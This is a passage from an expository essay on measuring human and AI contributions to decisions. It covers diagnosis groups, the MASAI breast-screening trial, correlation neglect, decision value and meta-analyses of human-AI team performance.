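Everyone starts with a weight of 1. On each practice case, the share of the group that got the answer wrong is added to the weight of each member who got it right. In a group of three, a member gains 2/3 for being the only one right, 1/3 if one other is also right, and nothing if all three are right. The weights reward members for being right when others are wrong, much as contribution does, but a wrong answer doesn't lower a member's weight. Zöller and colleagues learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested the groups on the rest.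 Each model had its own weight, but the doctors shared one because many of them had answered only a few cases.

### What each side added

Mixed groups generally did better than groups of only doctors or only models. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, usually improved a group of doctors slightly. Adding either of the two best models helped more than adding another doctor. The five models together did better than 85% of the doctors on the cases those doctors had answered, yet adding doctors still improved the models' merged list.

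Zöller and colleagues attribute this to doctors and models making different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model.

These figures also limit what either side can add, because the merged list can't include a diagnosis that neither side lists. The table shows this limit for the model that missed the fewest cases.

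| Doctors | Missed by the doctors | Missed by the model | Missed by both | Most the model could add | Most the doctors could add |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 49% | 34% | 24% | 25 points | 10 points |
| Group of five | 22% | 34% | 15% | 7 points | 19 points |

In a quarter of all cases, the same model could supply the correct diagnosis when a lone doctor had missed it, but it could do this in only 7% of cases for five doctors who had already pooled their lists.

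Doctors and models also miss many of the same cases, because some cases are hard for both. One doctor and this model both miss 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their misses were unrelated.

Merging still works well because wrong diagnoses tend to differ from one another. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, but SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders, so each wrong diagnosis tends to collect few points while the points for the correct one add up. Two models put the same wrong diagnosis first more often than a doctor and a model did, so a doctor's list is a better check on a model's mistakes than an equally accurate second model's list would be.

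The gains would probably be smaller in a clinic. The platform's editors may favour instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound.

### Newer models

The gap between models and doctors has grown since then. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that a new Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

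Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, measured how far the mistakes of newer AI systems overlap with those of doctors, but did not merge any answers. They compared eight doctors with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and Doctorina, which is made by the company where most of the researchers work. In 150 simulated Polish-language consultations, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 57% of the time and the AI systems' 67% to 82% of the time.

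All five AI systems were wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those, every doctor who answered was wrong too. So someone who could always tell which system was right would have gained at most one case in 150 from the doctors. But in 72 other cases, some systems were right and others were wrong, and a doctor's vote might have helped to choose between them. Only one or two doctors answered each case, so a larger group might also have caught more of the mistakes that all five systems made.

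### Checking for shared errors

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap on their own cases before adopting a model.

In a worked example from Amoei and colleagues, the doctor alone is wrong in 8% of cases, the model alone in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.7% of cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could reject any model whose rate of shared errors is more than 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. The model in this example would be rejected because its rate is 2.1 times the expected one.

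That threshold is a poor test of contribution. The model in the example is right in 84% of the cases that the doctor gets wrong. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to a second doctor, which would happen in only about 14% of cases. If the second doctor always settled them correctly, the error rate would fall from 9.5% to 1.5%. The best model in the table above would also fail to meet the threshold, at 1.4 times the independent rate, although it improved the doctors' diagnoses.

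The ratio is more useful as a warning against assuming that two checks make a missed diagnosis very unlikely. Estimating it also takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues calculate that even a doctor and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

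In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score. On scans that scored 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the scan without them. Radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for more tests.

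The figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
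|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The increase in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant. The 12% drop in cancers found between screenings was not.

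The increase in the share comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the 65 extra cancers may be due to chance. Others would probably have been found later without AI, and a few might never have caused harm. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers, 82 of them found between screenings, its share would have been 76.9%.

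Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, with no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. This suggests that many of the early diagnoses were useful.

### The arrangement and the algorithm

The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm itself. Most scans in the AI group were read by one radiologist instead of two. The radiologists also knew the risk scores, could see the software's marks, and were told to recall women with the riskiest 1% of scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Separating these effects would require more groups, such as one in which a single radiologist read every scan without AI.

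A leave-one-out test would compare the same radiologists with and without the AI. Because the trial also removed a radiologist from most scans, its result is roughly what the AI added minus what the second reader would have added. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. The AI group found 1.4 more per 1,000 than two radiologists did, so it may have found about 1.9 more than one radiologist would have without AI. This figure is rough because the 0.44 comes from other screening programmes.

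The radiologists also changed the result by overruling the software. In Lång and colleagues' interim analysis, the software flagged 490 women's scans as extra high risk. The radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 of them had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added 301 recalls to the group's total of 861.

The radiologists may also have improved with practice. The AI group found 20% more cancers at screening than the control group among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists became used to the AI and trusted it more, although the change is small enough that it could be due to chance. The researchers are keeping the mammograms to test newer software on them. Those tests will produce new risk scores, but they won't show how radiologists would have responded to the scores.

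ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to isolating the AI's contribution. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it, so the researchers could compare different groups of readers on the same women. Hernström and colleagues report that in this study and a Hungarian one, one radiologist plus AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from its different software or from letting radiologists see the AI's results while reading.

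### Saved work as a contribution

With AI support, each woman's scan took an average of 1.15 readings instead of 2.07, a 44% reduction, so the same number of readings would cover 80% more women. This would have been valuable even if the AI group had found no extra cancers, especially since many countries are short of breast radiologists.

A score based only on accuracy would miss this benefit. One remedy is to subtract the cost of the readings and the software from the value of the diagnoses before calculating the contribution. If accuracy is equal, the AI then has a positive contribution whenever it costs less than the work it saves. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. At that rate, the AI saved about 18 hours of work per 1,000 women, which adds up to roughly six months of one radiologist's time over the whole trial. The researchers did not time the readings,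 so this estimate assumes that a scan takes as long to read with AI as without it.

The same reasoning applies to Zöller and colleagues' groups. If adding a model helped as much as adding another doctor, an accuracy score would rate the two equally, even though using the model would free that doctor to see other patients.

Other screening programmes have also reduced work without losing accuracy, though not in randomised trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national programme, AI reduced the reading workload by a third. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, and false alarms fell from 2.4% to 1.6%. Savings in other countries will depend on the software and the radiologists. MASAI used one AI product at a single reading centre, where most radiologists had more than five years' experience.

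Saving work would not justify missing more cancers, so MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported reading could lead to over 20% more cancers between screenings than double reading. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. An 18% increase would have meant about 17 more women with such cancers in a group of this size.

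## What advice is worth to someone who already knows something

In the MASAI trial, the group's judgment was the decision one radiologist made after seeing the software's risk score. No formula merged the radiologists' readings with the software's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theory of what the AI contributes in this arrangement.

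They measure information by how much it could reduce the expected loss of someone who used it perfectly. The loss can be any penalty that depends on the decision and the truth, such as squared error. Let $L(S)$ be the lowest expected loss that a person can reach with information $S$, and $L_0$ the lowest they can reach with none. The value of the information is

$$v(S)=L_0-L(S).$$

If $A$ is the AI's advice, $v(A)$ is its standalone value. If $H$ is what the human already knows, the AI's marginal value is

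$$v(A\mid H)=v(A,H)-v(H)=L(H)-L(H,A).$$

This is the AI's leave-one-out contribution to a group of two, except with the information combined in the best possible way instead of by an average or a median. It can't be negative, because a perfect user would ignore useless advice, but a real person may gain much less.

### When the more accurate AI is worth less

In the earlier example, a building project needs permits from two offices, and each office has an independent 50% chance of granting one. Ann knows the first office's decision and can consult one of two AIs. The first AI also has that decision, plus a draft of the second office's decision that matches the final one 75% of the time. The second AI has only the second office's final decision.

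Without any information, the best forecast is 25%, with an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Ann's information alone improves the expected score to 0.125. Half the time she knows that the project is dead and scores 0. Otherwise she says 50% and scores 0.25.

The first AI also scores 0 when the first office refuses. Otherwise it forecasts 75% or 25%, depending on the draft, and has an expected score of 0.1875. Its average score is 0.094. Ann knows nothing that this AI doesn't, so consulting it brings her average to 0.094 too.

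The second AI alone scores 0.125, the same as Ann. Together they know both decisions and score 0.

| | Brier score alone | Standalone value | Brier score with Ann | Marginal value to Ann |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First AI | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Second AI | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.125 |

The first AI is the better forecaster, but the second AI's advice is worth four times as much to Ann. Economists call two pieces of information *substitutes* if each is worth less to someone who has the other, as with Ann's information and the first AI's. They are *complements* if each is worth more, as with Ann's information and the second AI's.

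Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can be anything from zero upwards. Their low-end example is an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert and finds the same things in it. Their high-end example is a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI that each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. After a single flag, the chance that the patient is sick is 6.5%, because false alarms among the many healthy people outnumber the true cases. If both raise a flag and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

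Suppose treatment makes sense only when the probability of disease is above 50%. Then neither the doctor's flag nor the AI's could justify treatment by itself, so each has a standalone value of zero. Using both would send 49% of the sick for treatment.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Unlike Ann, most people don't know exactly what each AI has access to, so they may mistake a repetition of their own evidence for confirmation. This mistake is called *correlation neglect*.

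Suppose a clinic manager has ten independent estimates of the number of patients on Monday, each with an expected squared error of 100. Their average has an expected squared error of 10. An AI then reports the average of four estimates, three of which the manager already has. The manager assumes all four are new, so gives the AI's average four fourteenths of the weight.

The three shared estimates now count twice. The manager's other seven and the AI's one new estimate count once. The expected squared error is 100 times the sum of the squared counts, divided by the square of their total:

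$$100\times\frac{7\times1^2+3\times2^2+1\times1^2}{14^2}=10.2.$$

The manager did slightly better without the AI. Worse, the manager believes that the forecast rests on 14 independent estimates and has an expected squared error of only 7.1.

Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and some other losses, a person's actual gain equals the AI's marginal value minus the increase in error from misusing its advice. The best possible use of the AI's average would have cut the manager's error to 9.7, so the AI's marginal value is 0.3. Misuse added 0.5 to the error, so the manager's error rose by 0.2 overall.

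They call the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has the *overlap*, $\lambda$. If the human has $h$ estimates and the AI has $a$, neglecting the overlap makes the human worse off when

$$a<h(2\lambda-1).$$

Even a weak AI helps if the overlap is below one half. Above that, a weak AI does harm, and only a strong enough one helps. At the manager's overlap of 75%, the AI needs more than five estimates to help. Once it has more than about 12, the manager would do better to adopt its average unchanged than to keep double counting. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI alone.

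A more capable AI's evidence doesn't necessarily overlap less with the human's. If the AI draws more evidence at random from the same pool, the share that the human already has stays about the same. Amin and colleagues therefore treat overlap as fixed within a field such as radiology unless the AI gains access to new kinds of data or people change how they work.

### Do people really neglect the overlap?

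The standard laboratory evidence comes from Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Their measure of neglect is 0 for someone who corrects fully for repeated information and 1 for someone who ignores the repetition. The median was 0.68 among people who received correlated information and 0.05 among those whose information was independent. With higher stakes, the median was still 0.65. But in a simpler version of the task it was zero, which suggests that people can avoid the mistake when the overlap is easy to see.

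*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists mistakenly treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own information. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and on average gained nothing from them.

These two mistakes can partly offset each other, because someone who gives the AI little weight also gives little weight to whatever it repeats. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this effect for yes-or-no decisions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. A person who ignores overlap entirely but otherwise gives the AI its proper weight can be worse off once the overlap exceeds 50%. If that person gives the AI only a fraction $\beta$ of its proper weight, the threshold rises to $1-\beta/2$.

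Kong and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's answer. In 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, $\beta$ was 0.285. At that level of trust, the AI could do harm only if the overlap exceeded 86%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The estimate was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

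ChatBench is therefore a poor test of correlation neglect. Kong and colleagues could rule out complete neglect, but the overlap was too small to tell how much of it the workers noticed. Distrust was the more harmful mistake, at least with GPT-4o. The workers followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements, and a simulated rule that followed it in 92% raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the same method lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The rule used only the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question, whereas the workers could read Llama's answer and notice bad reasoning.

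### Using advice of unknown quality

Even someone who reasons perfectly needs to know how good the advice is. A scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of 1,000 experiments and compare its predictions with their own, but they have to run the experiments to find out which predictions are right. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study what someone in this position can safely gain from the advice.

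In the main model, the person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how closely the AI's forecasts follow those forecasts, but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. The person starts with their own best forecast and adds a small multiple of the AI's forecast. They want a multiple that lowers their expected squared error at every level of AI quality they consider possible.

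Let $\delta$ be the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that the person considers possible, and $\gamma$ the largest possible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in the truth that the person's forecasts already explain. Byun and Wilder prove that a safe positive multiple exists exactly when

$$\gamma<\delta(1-R^2).$$

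The more errors the AI and the person share, the more accurate the AI must be, or the less accurate the person, for its advice to help. If their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the advice helps as long as the AI's answers are guaranteed to be positively related to the truth.

Since the person can observe $c$, the covariance between the AI's forecasts and their own, the condition simplifies to $\delta>c$. This means the AI's forecasts must be certain to covary more with the truth than with the person's forecasts. The guaranteed fall in squared error is then $(\delta-c)^2$ divided by the variance of the AI's forecasts.

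Suppose the number of patients at the clinic has a variance of 100, and the manager's forecasts explain half of it, leaving an expected squared error of 50. The AI's forecasts have a variance of 64 and a covariance of 30 with the manager's. All forecasts are differences from the usual number of patients.

| Smallest possible covariance between the AI and the truth | Multiple of the AI's forecast to add | Guaranteed fall in squared error |
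|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 0.47 | 14.1 |

In the last row, the AI's errors are at worst uncorrelated with the manager's. If the manager assumed a covariance of at least 40 but the true covariance was 20, following the second row would raise the squared error by 4.7. A manager who knew the exact covariance could gain from the AI's forecast at any value other than 30, by subtracting some of the forecast if the covariance was lower. A manager who is uncertain of the covariance can't do this, even though the AI's information is the same.

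### Human and AI errors on real questions

Byun and Wilder then measured error correlations in two sets of forecasts. On ForecastBench, GPT-5's errors had a correlation of 0.963 with those of human experts. In 43 social-science survey experiments, where people and GPT-5-mini predicted effect sizes, the correlation was 0.216. Both correlations are positive, which is the difficult case.

The ForecastBench figure is hard to trust. As with Spiro's correlation of 0.77, surprising outcomes alone can produce a high correlation on yes-or-no questions. The human forecasts in this data also have a squared error of 0.514, about twice what always answering 50% would give. ForecastBench's superforecasters do far better than that in other analyses. When Byun and Wilder told GPT-5 to give an unreasonable forecast, opposite to what typical forecasters would say, its squared error fell from 0.451 to 0.216.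 A fault in matching forecasts to outcomes may explain these results. Whatever the cause, forecasts that are mostly on the wrong side produce large errors in the same direction, which raises the correlation.

Byun and Wilder changed the prompts to try to make the models' errors more useful. They asked the models to correct for likely human mistakes, to reason differently from people or from their own first attempt, and to ignore background information. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset, when they told GPT-5-mini to oppose typical forecasters in predicting the survey experiments.

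In the survey experiments, an advisor's accuracy was a poor guide to its contribution. The errors in this table are in thousandths, and the human forecasts alone had a squared error of 5.24 after calibration.

| Prompt | Model's squared error | Error correlation with people | Fall in squared error when added to people's forecasts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reason differently from first attempt | 18.5 | 0.213 | 0.05 |
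| Correct for likely human error | 23.0 | 0.175 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary prompt | 28.5 | 0.216 | 0.14 |
| Oppose typical forecasters | 35.1 | −0.338 | 0.34 |

The least accurate version contributed the most, and the two most accurate contributed the least. But the largest improvement was only 6%, and the differences between prompts may be partly noise. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers would need to train models to complement people, because prompting is unreliable.

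### Information that changes no decision

Squared error rewards any improvement in a forecast, however small, but a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient gains nothing from a better forecast that leads to the same choice. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object on these grounds to tests that show only whether one party has information the other lacks.

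Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of being sick and can consult one of two AIs. The first AI raises the doctor's estimate to 60% in 40% of cases and lowers it to 10% in the rest. The second raises it to 37% in 80% of cases and lowers it to 2% in the rest. Both sets of estimates average 30%, as they must if the doctor's first estimate was sound.

The value of each AI depends on the rewards for the doctor's choice. In the first of these two reward tables, both kinds of correct decision earn the same reward. The second is for a dangerous infection with a cheap, safe treatment.

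| | Equal stakes: sick | Equal stakes: healthy | Dangerous infection: sick | Dangerous infection: healthy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Treat | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Don't treat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With equal stakes, the doctor should treat when the estimate is above 50%. Without advice, the doctor doesn't treat and expects a reward of 0.70. When the first AI raises the estimate to 60%, the doctor treats, which increases the expected reward from 0.40 to 0.60. This happens 40% of the time, so the AI is worth 0.08. The second AI never moves the estimate above 50%, so it is worth nothing.

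With the dangerous infection, the doctor should treat when the probability is above 5%, and would treat without advice. The first AI never moves the estimate below 10%, so it is now worth nothing. The second lowers it to 2% in a fifth of cases. In those cases, not treating has an expected reward of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for treating, so the AI is worth 0.12 on average.

| | Fall in the doctor's Brier score | Value with equal stakes | Value with the dangerous infection |
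|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First AI | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Second AI | 0.02 | 0 | 0.12 |

The first AI improves the doctor's forecasts three times as much, but it is useless for the infection. Shah and colleagues prove that the value of consulting any source equals its expected *boundary regret*, which is how much the person would lose by keeping their original choice after hearing the new information. Boundary regret is zero for advice that never changes the best choice.

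To test how much this matters, Shah and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions. A model made the decision and a radiologist advised it, reversing the usual roles. When both kinds of correct decision earned the same reward, advice that improved the model's forecast more also tended to be more valuable, with an average correlation of 0.48. When correctly leaving a healthy patient alone earned five times as much as correctly treating a sick one, the model had to assign a probability of at least 83% to the condition before treating. The advice then had no estimated value for 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the advice had an estimated value of zero in 97%.

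The distinction also affects which cases scarce experts should review. With equal rewards and enough time to review a fifth of the cases, choosing cases by expected decision value produced 16 more correct decisions per 100 cases than no review, while choosing them by expected improvement in the forecast produced nine more.

This objection means that a hospital buying an AI for one decision should score it with the rewards for that decision. It doesn't make the Brier score a bad measure for a public forecast, which many people may use for decisions with different stakes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly for judging predictive systems by their effects on decisions and outcomes. It cites a trial in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for job seekers, so even good recommendations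 could have contributed very little.

### What a tester would have to measure

Kong and colleagues list four things a tester must record for each case: the person's answer without the AI, the AI's own answer, the person's answer after seeing it, and the truth. Estimating decision value also requires a reward table.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, give a procedure for estimating the marginal value:

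1. Train one statistical model to predict the truth from the person's unaided answers, and another to predict it from those answers and the AI's.
2. For each case, find the best decision according to each model.
3. Score both decisions against the truth and average the difference.

The tester should score the models on cases they weren't trained on. Comparing the person's answers with and without the AI then gives the actual gain, which can differ a lot from the gain that the models' scores suggest. In data on detecting faked videos, Guo and colleagues estimated that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value and people's unaided judgments about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%.

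Guo and colleagues also tested whether a higher marginal value leads to better decisions. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices before and after seeing a prediction from one of two AIs. Both AIs had typical errors of about 14%, but one used two features of the houses that people couldn't interpret. That AI's estimated marginal value was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the other.

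The AI with more new information reduced people's errors by 6.2 points and the other by 6.0, a much smaller difference than the estimates suggested. Both gains exceed the marginal values, probably because the AIs also corrected people's poor use of features that people did understand. Most of the advantage came from the display that highlighted the features that gave the AI information people lacked. With that display, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. Judging by the averages, the AI with less new information helped slightly more with the other displays. People may therefore need to see which part of the advice is new before they can benefit from it.

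The measured value of advice also depends on how the tester records the person's answer. If a doctor writes only "no" whether the chance of disease seems to be 2% or 40%, an AI that separates those cases will appear to add information that the doctor already had. Recording probabilities reduces this problem. Errors in the estimated probabilities can also make advice appear valuable when it adds nothing. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulations, distorting probabilities enough to turn 50% into 73% produced a positive estimated value in about half of the cases whose true value was zero.

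Finally, results from one topic may not carry over to another. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for the human and AI forecasts on all but one topic and tested them on the topic left out. For survey experiments on attitudes to immigration, the squared error was six times as high as with weights fitted on that topic. On ForecastBench, weights from other topics did better in two cases out of four, perhaps because they were fitted on more data. A tester therefore needs known outcomes from the topic on which people will use the AI, and a new topic may not have any yet.

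## Experiments with human-AI teams

Many experiments have measured how much people gain in practice when they see an AI's answer before making a decision.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that each tested people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI. It expressed differences in standard deviations to compare results measured on different scales. Across 370 comparisons, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better on average than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better in that experiment, so on average the teams did not achieve complementarity.

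The result depended on the task and on who was better at it:

| Experiments | Team's result compared with the better of the two |
|---|---:|
| All | −0.23 |
| People more accurate than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI more accurate than the people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (not significant) |

In more than 95% of the comparisons, a person made the final decision, which helps to explain the losses. Suppose a person is right 55% of the time and an AI 73%. If the person follows the AI in a random share $s$ of their disagreements, their accuracy is

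$$55\%+s\times18\%,$$

which can't exceed the AI's 73%. To do better than the AI, the person must have some ability to tell which disagreements the AI has right.

In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues on spotting fake hotel reviews, people with the AI were right 69% of the time. They would have scored the same by following the AI in a random 78% of the cases where they disagreed with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust an AI's answer.

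Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, and checked samples of the agents' work. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. Teams tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding comes from comparing different experiments, so the division of work may not be the cause.

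### Learning when to trust the AI

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the experiments behind the 2024 verdict. That verdict was overly pessimistic, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's October 2026 press release announcing the reanalysis, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*.

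In the typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and were never told the right answers, so they had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments in which participants were told the right answers. The table compares teams with the better of their two members, again in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

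| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. Without feedback, a convincing explanation may lead people to accept a wrong answer.

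The evidence for this is still tentative. None of the experiments compared people who received feedback with people who didn't, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Both positive averages have intervals that include zero, and the +0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons. But most papers reported average accuracy over the whole session, including the cases people saw before they had learned anything, so the benefit of learning may be larger than these figures suggest. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, people gradually learned to follow the AI when it was better than they were, but only if they had useful signals to learn from.

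Feedback also has to be prompt and accurate, which is easier to arrange in a laboratory than in many jobs. A radiologist may not learn for months that a scan showed an early cancer.

### The choice of baseline

Cabrera and colleagues also asked people to classify pictures of birds, with an AI that was exactly as accurate as the one for hotel reviews.

| | Fake reviews | Birds |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
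| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with the AI | 69% | 90% |
| Gain over people alone | +14 points | +9 points |
| Gain over the AI alone | −4 points | +17 points |
| Gain over the better of the two | −4 points | +9 points |

Adding the AI improved on the performance of people alone more in the review task than in the bird task. But the human-AI team outperformed both people alone and the AI alone only in the bird task.

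The AI's marginal contribution is the team's gain over people alone, and the people's marginal contribution is the team's gain over the AI alone. The team's gain over the better of the two is always the smaller of these contributions, so complementarity means that both are positive. With the hotel reviews, adding the AI to the people raised the score by 14 points, but adding the people to the AI lowered it by 4 points.

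The right baseline therefore depends on what the user can change. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, a hospital choosing an AI should ask how much the AI improves the doctor's decisions. A company that could let the AI work alone should ask how much its staff improve on the AI's decisions. Someone free to use a person, an AI or both should compare the team with whichever of the two does better alone.

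This strictest baseline is slightly unfair to teams when people and AI are about equally good, because it uses the higher of the two measured scores, which may be higher only by luck. If both are right 70% of the time, and each measured score has a standard error of 4 points, the higher score will average about 72.3%. A team that was also right 70% of the time would appear to fall short by about 2.3 points. The effect mostly disappears when one side is clearly better.

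### Training an AI for the team

If the team's result is what matters, a developer could try to train the AI for it directly. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried this with small prediction models and a simulated user. The user either accepts the AI's answer or spends effort solving the case alone. With their main settings, the payoffs are:

| | Right | Wrong |
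|---|---:|---:|
| Accept the AI's answer | 1 | −1 |
| Solve the case alone | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The simulated user never makes a mistake, so solving a case alone always earns 0.5. Accepting an answer that is right with probability $p$ earns $2p-1$ on average, which is more than 0.5 when $p$ is above 75%. The user therefore accepts whenever the AI's confidence is at least 75%. Below that level, the user ignores the AI's answer, so its accuracy doesn't matter. A model that gets worse on those cases can still be better for the team if it handles more of the others confidently.

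Bansal and colleagues first trained each model for accuracy, then retrained it to maximize an estimate of the team's payoff. If $h$ is the probability the AI assigns to the true answer, the estimate is $2h-1$ when the user accepts the AI's answer and 0.5 when the user solves the case. On artificial data designed to show the effect, retraining a simple linear model lowered its accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's actual payoff from 0.593 to 0.654.

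On real data, the estimated payoff usually rose while the actual payoff fell. These are the results for linear models:

| Prediction task | Accuracy | Estimated payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deaths in hospital | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| German loans | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Credit risk | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
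| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

The credit-risk model ended up with low confidence in every case, so the user had to decide them all and earned 0.5 each time. The reoffending figures fit the same pattern.

Part of the problem is that the estimated payoff isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the AI is 80% confident on a group of cases and right on 80% of them. Accepting its answers earns 0.6 on average, but the estimate counts each right answer as 0.6 and each wrong one as −0.6, which averages 0.36. This is below the 0.5 from solving the case, so training can push the AI's confidence below 75% even though the user would have done better to accept.

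Bansal and colleagues also searched directly for models with the highest actual payoff, using versions of the data with only two features. On the four real tasks, the change in payoff on new cases ranged from −0.016 to +0.007. They showed that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate, but on real data they found almost no gain from training the AI for team performance.

### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

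An AI can help people more without becoming more accurate if its confidence shows them when to rely on it. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with 110 people, who watched 100 three-second animations of moving dots and judged which of four colours was the most common in each. They gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answer. They learned the right answer after each animation.

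Li and Steyvers varied the AI's *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is the chance that it is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Sensitivity differs from calibration. An AI that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its sensitivity is only 50% because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

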